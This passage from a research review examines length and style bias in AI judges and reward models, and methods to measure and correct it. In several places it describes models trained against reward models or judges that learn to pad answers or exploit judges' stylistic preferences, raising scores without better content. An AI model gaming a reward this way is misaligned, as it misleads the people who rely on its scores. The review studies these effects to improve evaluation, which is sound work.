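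The people in this study also favored detailed answers at least as much as the judge did. Going from concise to detailed answers raised the human win rate by 51 points and the judge's by 50. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AI judges simply overvalue length. Perhaps human and AI preferences are similar for detail a model adds on request, and differ more for the text that some models learn to add during training.

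AdapAlpaca's 200-word ranges are wide enough that a 40-word answer may be compared with a 180-word reference. This may be why GPT-4's concise answers won only 30% of the time against its own supposedly length-matched references. For long answers, GPT-4 may have padded its references to reach the required length, making them easy to beat. And if longer answers win because they contain more useful information, matching lengths removes that advantage, as a regression does.

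Hu and colleagues also used the benchmark to test direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers and tends to make its answers longer. For the largest of three Tülu 2 models, DPO raised the win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points with matched references. For the smallest, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. Most of the improvement remained with matched references in each case, although the remaining share is lower on the log-odds scale, between a little over half and two thirds.

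### Other tastes of the judge

Correcting for length does not remove the judge's other preferences, and developers soon began optimizing for the corrected score. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) combined several improvements to DPO and raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, against the GPT-4 Turbo baseline from 22.9% to 51.7%. It is far more likely that training reinforced other features the judge favors than that the model became slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo.

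In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts that uses an AI judge. They had four AI judges rate answers on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, as well as overall. Across the tested models, the style rating had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall rating, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness.

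A correlation of 0.999 is suspiciously high. The same judge gave both ratings in the same reply, so its "style" rating may have mostly reflected its overall impression. A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. Feuer and colleagues rewrote one model's answers in several ways and measured how much its score fell. A sarcastic tone lowered the score by 96% and extreme compression by 63%, while changing one important fact in each answer lowered it by only 13%. The changes differ in extent, since the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one claim, but an important factual error should still lower the score by more than 13%.

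They also built SOS-Bench (for "Substance Outweighs Style"), which combines 19 existing benchmarks of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known correct answers. The table below shows the effect of adding DPO to versions of Llama 3 8B first trained on three different datasets.

| First training dataset | Arena-Hard score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
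| Tülu | +8.1 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 |
| Magpie | +22.8 | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 |
| UltraChat | +4.6 | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 |

The AI judge's Arena-Hard score for the Magpie model more than doubled while the model's world knowledge declined. The score was therefore a misleading measure of general progress.

Feuer and colleagues go further and say that judges' preferences *do not correlate* with concrete measures of alignment, though their own results support a weaker claim. Among eight leading models, Arena-Hard correlated at 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. Chatbot Arena's human votes correlated at only 0.65 and 0.68, and eight models are too few to make much of the difference. In the DPO results, the largest rise in the judge's score also came with the largest rise in safety. The study does establish that a model's score from a judge can rise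 a lot while its knowledge improves little or not at all. Because the study used Arena-Hard without length or style control, it can't show whether either would have helped.

### Arena-Hard's style terms and a separate score for length

Arena-Hard has since adopted the arena's style control. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 supports it for token length and markdown, and has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li et al., 2025) reported a 98.6% correlation between the original benchmark and human preference rankings. The objection to AlpacaEval's 0.98 applies here too, because close agreement with voters may include agreement about presentation.

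Wordiness can also be reported separately, leaving the quality score unchanged. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer, such as a request for a capital city or a single shell command. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond that answer. The median excess varied by a factor of ten or more across 76 models.

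This avoids having to decide how much of an answer's length is useful, because almost none of the excess length is useful on these prompts. It doesn't work for requests such as an essay or a diagnosis, where nobody can say what the shortest sufficient answer is. Still, a user who dislikes wordy answers can act on this number more easily than on a win rate at a hypothetical length.

### Newer judges and length

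The judges have also changed, though studies from 2026 disagree about how much. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. They conclude that length bias is now a minor concern, at least with the single set of judging instructions they used.

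These figures are suspiciously small. Better answers are often somewhat longer, so even a judge that ignores length should show some correlation with it. With 2,391 comparisons, chance alone would typically move the figure by about 0.02, yet all 21 judges, including weak ones from 2024, stayed within about 0.01 of zero. Swapping the order of the two answers without swapping their recorded lengths could produce such numbers, because the results from the two orders would cancel out. This explanation is speculation, but the result needs repeating before anyone drops length control because of it.

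Other tests find biases that are smaller than before but not negligible. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same harmless padding to answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for a very small Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones.

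Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that the effect of length on AI judges has reversed. Padding the better of two answers with redundant phrases raised its share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts by 9 points, but lowered its share by between 10 and 19 points with five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All the judges were told to ignore length, so the newer ones were either disobeying or penalising the loss of clarity. The latter seems likely, since the two answers in each pair differed mainly in how clear and coherent they were. Presentation still affected the newer judges' verdicts, as rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered its share by between 55 and 77 points.

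Length control can backfire when a judge penalizes padding. If longer answers lose more often, the length coefficient is negative, and setting the length term to zero raises the score of a model that writes too much, restoring points the judge was right to deduct. If the judge also rewards useful detail, the two effects may cancel and leave a coefficient near zero, even though the content of the extra text strongly affects the judge's decisions. Benchmark builders who replace an old judge should therefore re-estimate the coefficient and check its sign before applying the correction.

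## Rewriting answers to change the style and keep the content

Lukassen and colleagues lengthened an answer on purpose and recorded how the verdicts changed. This kind of test can distinguish between the two imaginary worlds described earlier, in which the judge rewarded either length itself or reasoning that made answers longer. Recorded votes can't, because every vote was equally likely in both worlds. If someone adds empty sentences to a random half of the answers, the padded answers win more often in the first world but not in the second, because padding adds length without adding reasoning.

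Rewriting an answer to test one feature of its style only works if the rewrite changes nothing else. Researchers usually have a language model do the rewriting, and language models tend to polish the text as they go. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a model had been told to improve. They tended to prefer the model's versions, mainly for clarity and excitement, and found them slightly more authentic, though the prompt hadn't mentioned authenticity. So if an experimenter has a model lengthen an answer and compares the result with the original, the comparison measures the combined effect of the added length and the model's polish.

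### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, deal with this by giving both sides of the comparison the same polish. Their method estimates how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, affects a reward model's score:

1. Take an answer and note whether it has the attribute.
2. Have a language model reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have the same model rewrite that version to restore the attribute.
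4. Score the two rewrites and subtract, leaving out the original.

Let $R$ be the score and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ the rewrite of answer $y$ with the attribute present ($w=1$) or absent ($w=0$). For an answer that starts with the attribute, the difference is

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

and for an answer that starts without it,

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(y,1)) - R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0))$$

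The estimated effect is the average of δ over all the answers.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated this cancellation with film reviews. They put typos into those that began with a vowel and estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be about zero. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel, the spelling stayed correct and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, zero. As the researchers put typos into more of the words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

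The method rests on two assumptions. The rewriter's unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to everything else. Write $z$ for the content that the rewriter leaves alone and $\xi$ for the unintended changes, so that the score is $R_1(w,z) + R_2(\xi)$. The expected difference is then

$$E[\delta] = R_1(1,z) + E[R_2(\xi)] - R_1(0,z) - E[R_2(\xi)] = R_1(1,z) - R_1(0,z)$$

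The second assumption fails if, for example, corrected spelling raises the score of a long answer more than that of a short one.

### What the method found for length and sentiment

Reber and colleagues tested the effect of length on a classifier that detects whether a film review is positive, and whose output should therefore not depend on length. They drew a series of samples in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. A plain comparison of long and short reviews reflected that correlation and showed a large effect of length. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero across the samples, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly negative.

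On real reward models, the double-rewrite estimates for length were much smaller than those from plain comparisons, and the estimates for sentiment were larger. The scores they publish for eight sample answers to everyday questions give an idea of the difference for length:

| Comparison | Average gain from being long |
|---|---|
| Long originals and short originals | 0.014 |
| Each original and its rewrite | 0.019 |
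| The two rewrites | 0.002 |

Eight answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the full results show the same pattern. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons.

It may also reflect what the rewriter did with the content. When GPT-4o cuts a long answer and then lengthens it again, any detail it dropped and couldn't reinvent is missing from both rewrites, so the comparison doesn't count it. Short answers have a different problem. One of the eight only listed the advantages of solid-state drives. GPT-4o's longer version explained them, and its shortened version kept some of the explanation, so the two rewrites were probably closer in content than the original and the first rewrite. The small effect is therefore good evidence that words GPT-4o adds on request do little to raise these reward models' scores, but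 weaker evidence about how completeness affects the scores.

The first assumption can fail when the rewrite changes sentiment. One answer listed what a degree in criminal justice can do for a student. To make it negative, GPT-4o listed what the degree is *unable* to do, and the reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Making it positive again raised the score to 0.109. The reward model may well have penalized the negative version for being useless rather than for being gloomy. Rewriting twice can't cancel this, because only the negative version is useless. This one answer accounts for about a third of the average sentiment effect in the ten examples published from that dataset.

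Another way to isolate a feature is to add a control of the same length. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) tested whether reward models favor sentences with a "rather than" clause. All four models did, but replacing the clause with an ordinary one of equal length kept most of the gain in score. Without that control, the experimenters would have credited the phrase with an effect that came mostly from the added length.

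### Adding filler and cutting content

A judge that prefers long answers may favor length or completeness, and *Judging the Judges* uses two tests to tell which. In 50 *expansion* pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash elaborated on a short answer without adding facts. In 25 *truncation* pairs, a program cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, at the end of a sentence. The longer answer averaged about 2.7 times the length of the shorter one in both sets, but it contained more information only in the truncation pairs.

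A judge that rewards only length will choose the longer answer in both the truncation pairs and the expansion pairs. One that rewards completeness will choose the longer answer in the truncation pairs, but will call a tie or choose the shorter answer in the expansion pairs. Both tests are needed, because a judge that always prefers shorter answers would pass the expansion test, and one that always prefers longer answers would pass the truncation test.

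The expansion score below is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The truncation score is the number of pairs, out of 25, in which the judge chose the complete answer. "Reasoning" means the judge had to reason step by step before giving its verdict, and "combined" adds a scoring rubric and a second run with the answers in reverse order.

| Judge | Ordinary prompt: expansion | Ordinary prompt: truncation | Reasoning: expansion | Reasoning: truncation | Combined: expansion | Combined: truncation |
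|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 22 | +0.46 | 25 | +0.56 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 25 | +0.40 | 25 | +0.32 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 25 | +0.32 | 24 | +0.36 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 24 | +0.26 | 23 | +0.28 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 25 | +0.06 | 24 | +0.14 | 25 |

With the ordinary prompt, Claude and GPT-4o fit the pattern of a judge that rewards completeness. The study's conclusion that the other three favor length regardless of content is too strong. Llama chose the complete answer in 22 of 25 truncation pairs, a margin of at least 0.76 on the scale used for expansion, compared with 0.44 for filler. Both Gemini models show an even larger gap. These three judges seem to favor padding, but they favor real content more. Some of the gap may come from the way the program cut the answers, since a text that stops partway through its argument looks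 unfinished in addition to lacking content.

The samples are small. Claude's −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer in only six more pairs than the longer one, and the margin of error is up to ±0.28, so Claude may have no preference. Even a perfect 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate of 86%. The expansion pairs are also flawed, because in 16 of the 50 the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. The study scored these pairs by actual length, so it counted a judge that chose the original as preferring the longer answer.

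The prompts meant to reduce bias mostly increased the preference for filler, which rose in eight of ten comparisons with the ordinary prompt and fell in one. Yet the combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench from 58% to 69.5%. The rubric may explain both results. Two of its five criteria, completeness and depth of reasoning, encourage a judge to reward elaboration, and people may reward it too.

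The same study compared markdown with plain prose that had the same content. On 30 pairs, two people preferred markdown 57% of the time, GPT-4o 53%, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. This suggests that those four choose markdown more often than readers do. But the two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and one of them was the study's author.

### Plain ideas and packaged ones

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built SciStyleBench, a larger test for judges that score research ideas. They had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 variants of each of 600 ideas from machine-learning conference papers. Only some of the variants change just the style, for example by adding overconfident wording or a grand vision of the future. Others remove the idea's support, add a logical flaw or add real substance, and some combine weak substance with persuasive presentation.

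The benchmark has three measures. The *Style Bias Index* is defined with three versions of each idea, but the plain one cancels out of the formula:

$$\left|(J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{plain}}) - (J_{\text{para}} - J_{\text{plain}})\right| = \left|J_{\text{style}} - J_{\text{para}}\right|$$

$J$ is the judge's score and "para" is a simple paraphrase. The index is the average of this difference. Like RATE, it compares one rewrite with another, so any polish that DeepSeek adds to both should largely cancel. The second measure is how often the judge scores the version with better substance higher, and the third is how often it scores a strong idea in plain words above a weak one presented persuasively. Ties count as failures on the second and third measures.

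The second and third measures matter because a judge could get a perfect index by giving every idea the same score. One judge trained to review papers had a near-perfect index of 0.08 when given background literature from the idea's field, but it never scored the better idea higher.

Four general-purpose judges had these averages:

| Method | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Better substance recognized | Plain strong idea beats packaged weak one |
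|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judging | 0.566 | 50% | 55% |
| Told to consider style first | 0.581 | 55% | 57% |
| Style warnings from a large model | 0.999 | not averaged | 85% |
| Style warnings from a trained module | 0.501 | 76% | 90% |

The warnings from a large model clearly made the small judge Qwen3.5-4B overcorrect. With them, it chose the plain strong idea over a packaged weak one every time, up from 90%, but it recognized better substance in only 50% of pairs, down from 80%, and its Style Bias Index doubled. It had probably learned from the warnings to mark down anything that looked packaged, which helps when the packaged idea is the weak one but lowers accuracy elsewhere.

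The trained module did much better, though mainly by helping judges recognize substance, since the style index hardly fell. Its notes can indicate whether a change is stylistic or substantive, so some of the gain may come from giving the judge that answer rather than reducing the judge's sensitivity to style.

The index probably overstates bias. It averages five scores, and clarity, the score that changed most with style, should change when a rewrite makes an idea harder to follow. The index also uses absolute differences, so it counts random variation in a judge's scores as bias. The rewrites didn't always preserve the content. Two people checked a sample and judged the substance unchanged in about 93% of pairs, but in only 87.5% of the pairs with the most hype.

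### The price of an error

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) pitted presentation against accuracy directly. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answers to 40 general questions, varying length, factual errors and language mistakes, and edited them by hand where GPT-4 hadn't followed the instructions. The "major errors" were hard to miss. One answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

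The figures below show how many Elo points a correct answer of about 100 words lost with each change.

| Change | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the length | 121 | 133 | 386 | 268 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 | 276 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 | 621 | 341 |
| Grammatical mistakes | 76 | 54 | 711 | 416 |

The crowd workers penalized answers nearly twice as much for being cut to half the length as for being full of major errors. They rated the long, badly wrong answers 55 points above the short, correct ones. Careless clicking would shrink all of their penalties, but it wouldn't explain why they preferred the wrong answers. The experts rated the short, correct answers higher, and the two AI judges penalized bad grammar more than bad advice.

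Some of the penalty for short answers may be fair, because a 50-word answer can leave out something useful and the instructions listed level of detail as a criterion. GPT-4 also wrote each version separately, so the versions may differ in other ways. The AI judges are long out of date, but the crowd workers' result is still relevant to arenas, because voters there don't have to check facts either.

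As a remedy, Wu and Aji asked judges about accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. GPT-4 had rated long answers with several minor errors above short correct ones overall, but on accuracy alone it rated the correct ones well ahead. The crowd workers improved little and rated short answers with major errors almost as accurate as short correct ones. Separate questions can help a judge that weighs errors badly, but only if it notices them.

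### Trials with human readers

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a length experiment on expert readers. Lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the votes couldn't separate the effect of quality from that of length. The researchers then had Claude rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one by as much as it had been shorter. If the better document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new version had about 1,400.

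Twelve of the lawyers returned and made 300 comparisons with the new versions. The better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If reversing the length gap changed only the direction of length's effect, the better document would win 57% of the time at equal length, and length would account for about two thirds of its original lead.

That is a big assumption, because a model asked for 800 more words of legal analysis may well write some useful ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate length from substance. The lawyers also didn't re-judge any unchanged pairs, which would have shown how much their choices vary anyway. Still, the experiment found that changing a document's length affected the lawyers' choices, which the original votes had hidden. In those votes, the better document won about as often when it was slightly longer as when it was much longer, so a regression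 on the difference in length would have suggested that length hardly mattered.

Arena voters have not yet taken part in a comparable test. In August 2024, Li and colleagues announced "prospective randomized trials" of length and markdown, but no report of one appears to have been published. The April 2025 post on Arena's *sentiment control* still described the analysis as observational, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such experiments in 2026.

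The markdown trial would be easy to run. A program can strip the headers and bold text from a random half of the answers without changing a word, so the trial needs no rewriter and no correction for the polish a rewriter adds. Length is harder to test because any cut removes some content. The arena could instead randomly assign word limits to the models before they answer, and have experts check what the shorter answers left out.

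## Removing length and style from reward models

A length bias does more damage in a reward model than on a leaderboard, where it puts some models in the wrong order. Developers train other models to raise the reward model's score, and writing more is an easy way to do that, so the bias changes how those models write. Reward-model developers have tried more kinds of correction than arena operators have, and have produced the clearest evidence of overcorrection.

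### How a reward model learns that longer is better

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers replace its last layer so that it outputs one score, $r(x,y)$, for an answer *y* to a prompt *x*. They then train it on pairs in which an annotator preferred answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$, minimizing the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This loss falls when the model scores the winner higher, whatever the reason. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the longer answer won 58% of the pairs. On data like that, a model that could measure only length would minimize its loss by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Its average loss would fall from 0.693 to 0.680. The gain is small, but a model can learn to count words early because that is much easier than checking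 facts.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, tracked their model's dependence on length as it trained on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, where users' votes decided the winners. Very early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs where the longer answer had won and 57% of pairs where the shorter one had. Accuracy then stayed about the same on the first group and rose slowly on the second. The model's judgments also followed length more closely than the votes did, so it had exaggerated the users' preference for longer answers as well as copying it. The dependence on length tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

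In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how a reward model's preference for longer answers affects a language model trained with it. The correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT (human judgements of answers to general questions), 0.55 on Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and 0.67 on RLCD (artificial preferences between chatbot replies). When they used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise the WebGPT score, its average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared only answers of similar length, 2% of the rise in score remained, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

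They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on the number of tokens and a target length *L*:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

AI judges preferred answers from the model trained on the formula to the original model's answers 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the model trained on the real reward model. On the other two datasets, the formula did one percentage point better than the reward model.

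Another experiment suggests that the judges were not just rewarding length. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight ordinary WebGPT answers, the judges preferred it only 48% of the time, even though it averaged 141 tokens and the length-trained answers averaged only 118. The training also penalized the model for departing too far from its original way of writing. Without that penalty, the gain from training for length fell by half on WebGPT and almost disappeared on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty kept the model from reaching the target length with repetitive filler, so it wrote more descriptive answers instead. If so, training for length also improved the content, which makes the length bias hard to remove cleanly.

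Newer reward models' scores still correlate with length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (December 2025) measured a correlation of 0.533 for a standard reward model. The winning examples in its training data were shorter on average than the losing ones, at 623 tokens versus 707, including the prompt. They conclude that a reward model with standard training can learn "longer is better" even from data that doesn't favor length.

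That conclusion may be too strong. A few very long losing answers could raise the losers' average length even if the longer answer won most pairs. The 0.533 also pools answers to many different prompts, so it will include any tendency for some kinds of prompt to get long, high-scoring answers. Reber and colleagues' double rewrites gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than plain comparisons did.

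### Charging for every token

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed price for each token or character:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,\text{len}(y)$$

Developers often set α to 0.001 per character, so an answer that is 600 characters longer loses 0.6 points. The scale of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so this penalty can be large for one model and small for another. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tried it on eight reward models. It usually brought the models' rankings of chatbots closer to other rankings, but it made one model worse and had no effect on another.

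There is a price that removes the correlation exactly. Setting the covariance of $r'$ and length to zero gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(r, \text{len})}{\text{Var}(\text{len})}$$

which is the slope of a straight line through a plot of score against length. But as Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out, this covariance can keep changing while a language model trains on the reward, because the model's answers change. A price that was right at the start may soon be wrong.

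Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty to the current spread of scores to account for the scores' arbitrary units. With this penalty, the score did not rise during training on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers averaged 72 tokens instead of 94, and the judges preferred them to the uncorrected model's answers only 44% of the time.

The same penalty can go into DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the winning answer relative to the losing one, comparing each probability, π, with the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ then acts as the answer's reward, where β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Park and colleagues' length-regularized DPO (2024) adds a term for the difference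 in length, giving the loss

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(\text{len}(y_w) - \text{len}(y_l)\big)\right)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because it works like the style terms in an arena's regression. When the winner is longer, the length term already accounts for part of the win, so the model has less to learn from the pair. When the winner is shorter, the model has more to learn. In a comparison by Li, Cheng and colleagues, adding the length term shortened one model's answers only from 701 to 691 tokens and another's from 437 to 407, and raised their win rates with an AI judge by a little over 2 points.

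### Training a separate score for length

Instead of fixing a price in advance, a developer can let the reward model learn which part of its score comes from length. *ODIN* gives the model two outputs, or *heads*: a quality score *q* and a length score *g*. Their sum has to predict the annotators' choices, and a second term in the loss pushes them apart:

$$-\ln \sigma\big(q_w + g_w - q_l - g_l\big) + \lambda\Big(|\rho(q,\text{len})| - \rho(g,\text{len})\Big)$$

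Here ρ is the correlation within a batch of answers, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term is smallest when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect positive correlation with it. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses *q* alone as the reward.

To test this, Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained many language models with different settings and compared the best results at each answer length. Models trained on the quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward, even when the ordinary reward had a length penalty or a cap and more settings were tried. This test is fairer than comparing raw win rates because a method can't do well just by producing longer answers.

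*Loose Lips Sink Ships* (Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar idea called a *product of experts*. One expert judges content and the other judges length. Each gives its own probability that an answer wins, and training multiplies the two and rescales:

$$P = \frac{p_q\,p_g}{p_q\,p_g + (1-p_q)(1-p_g)} = \sigma\big((q_w - q_l) + (g_w - g_l)\big)$$

Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the two sides are equal and the formula is the same sum as in *ODIN*. The methods differ mainly in how they make the second score specialize in length. Shen and colleagues add noise to the length expert's input so that it can't easily use the content.

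Zero correlation with length is the right target only if better answers don't tend to be longer. If completeness makes answers both longer and better, the quality head can reach zero correlation only by undervaluing completeness. The rest of that value is captured by the length head, which the developer discards after training.

Li, Cheng and colleagues use a more general measure of dependence than correlation. A small classifier tries to tell from the reward model's internal representation *h* which answer in a pair is longer, while the reward model learns to make this difficult. The loss is

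$$L_{\text{preference}} + \lambda\, I(h; b)$$

where *b* records which answer is longer and *I* is mutual information, the amount that knowing *h* reveals about *b*. The training uses an estimated upper bound on *I*, since nobody can compute it exactly. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods they compared. That still leaves most of it, although some of what is left may reflect longer answers being better.

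All these methods require the developer to name the unwanted feature. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by splitting the representation into a "causal" part, which determines the reward, and a "non-causal" part. Training removes anything that predicts the annotators' choices from the non-causal part. They report less sensitivity to length and flattery, but it isn't obvious why the method should work. If annotators favor length, length predicts their choices, so training encourages the model to keep it in the causal part.

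### Subtracting a fitted curve

Huang, Qiu and colleagues leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{len}(y))$$

To estimate the bias, they plot the scores of many answers against length and fit a smooth curve, $\hat r$, by *locally weighted regression* (LOESS). At each length, the method fits a short line to answers of similar length, giving more weight to the closest ones and less to outliers. The corrected lead of one answer over another is

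$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \big(\hat r(\text{len}(y_1)) - \hat r(\text{len}(y_2))\big)$$

The curve shows how scores rise with length, but not why. Counting the whole rise as bias requires assuming that longer and shorter answers have equal true rewards on average. The correction depends on this assumption, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues state openly.

Take two answers to the question of how long to boil an egg. The long one has 500 tokens, the short one has 200, and the scores and curve are as follows:

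| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Curve's value at that length | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Corrected score | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The long answer led by 0.4 before the correction and trails by 0.4 after it. This reversal is right if both answers give the correct time and the long one adds only a history of the egg timer.

Now suppose the question is how to replace a bicycle's inner tube, and the lengths and scores are the same as before. The long answer says to check the tyre for the thorn that caused the puncture. The short one leaves this out, so the thorn will puncture the new tube too. The correction again reverses the order, this time wrongly. It can't treat the two cases differently because it uses only scores and lengths. The curve gives the long answer a bonus of 0.8, and that answer's original lead was 0.4, so reversing the order is right only when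 more than half of the bonus is bias.

On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known better answer, the curve combined with a fixed penalty raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.1 points on average, and no model lost more than about one point. The curve alone cut the average size of the correlation with length from 0.29 to 0.02, while the penalty alone cut it only to 0.21. Fitting a curve to the amount of markdown instead of length raised accuracy by 1.9 points. These are good results for a method that can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. They show that length had often misled the reward models on these pairs, but the assumption may not hold for other collections of answers.

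The curve needn't be a one-off correction. Zhao, Cai and colleagues train a small network *f* to predict the reward from length alone, then continue training the reward model with the loss

$$L_{\text{preference}} + |\rho(r, f(\text{len}))|$$

Training alternates between the two networks, eight steps at a time, so the curve is updated as the bias changes. The fitted curve rose steeply for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes dipped slightly for the longest. A fixed penalty per token would therefore penalize extra length too little in short answers and too much in long ones. The French arena votes showed a similar pattern.

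This training improved accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer had won, reduced it where the longer one had won, and lowered it slightly overall. Zhao, Cai and colleagues say the fall isn't a loss of judgement, because a model could get every pair won by the longer answer right just by measuring length. That is a fair point, but accuracy would fall in the same way if the reward model had stopped recognizing useful detail.

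### Signs of overcorrection

One way to remove a length bias before training is to balance the data so that longer answers win as often as shorter ones at every difference in length. When Singhal and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6% on WebGPT, where guessing would get 50%, and from 70% to 61.9% on Stack. On RLCD, accuracy fell by 7 points even though the correlation with length hardly changed. A form of data augmentation worked better, cutting the correlation on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 while accuracy rose by a point. Kim, Oh and Lee also add data in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, generating pairs of answers designed to separate content from verbosity.

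In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on WebGPT with balanced data, with *ODIN*'s two heads, and with their own adaptive method, and looked at which pairs the corrected models got wrong.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Errors where the longer answer won | Errors where the shorter answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 0.51 | 19% | 64% |
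| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 44% | 37% |
| Two heads | 57.9% | −0.07 | 45% | 39% |
| Adaptive | 63.2% | −0.02 | 30% | 47% |

Both established corrections more than doubled the errors on pairs where annotators had chosen the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call the prompts for these pairs "length-sensitive" and conclude that the corrections removed a legitimate preference. But the label means only that the longer answer won, and nobody checked whether those prompts needed a long answer. The uncorrected model's 19% error rate also makes it look better than it is, since a model that always picked the longer answer would make no errors on these pairs.

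The fall in overall accuracy has a similar weakness as evidence. Accuracy here means agreement with annotators, who may have favored padding. If they did, a perfectly corrected reward model would disagree with them wherever padding changed their choice, and its accuracy would fall.

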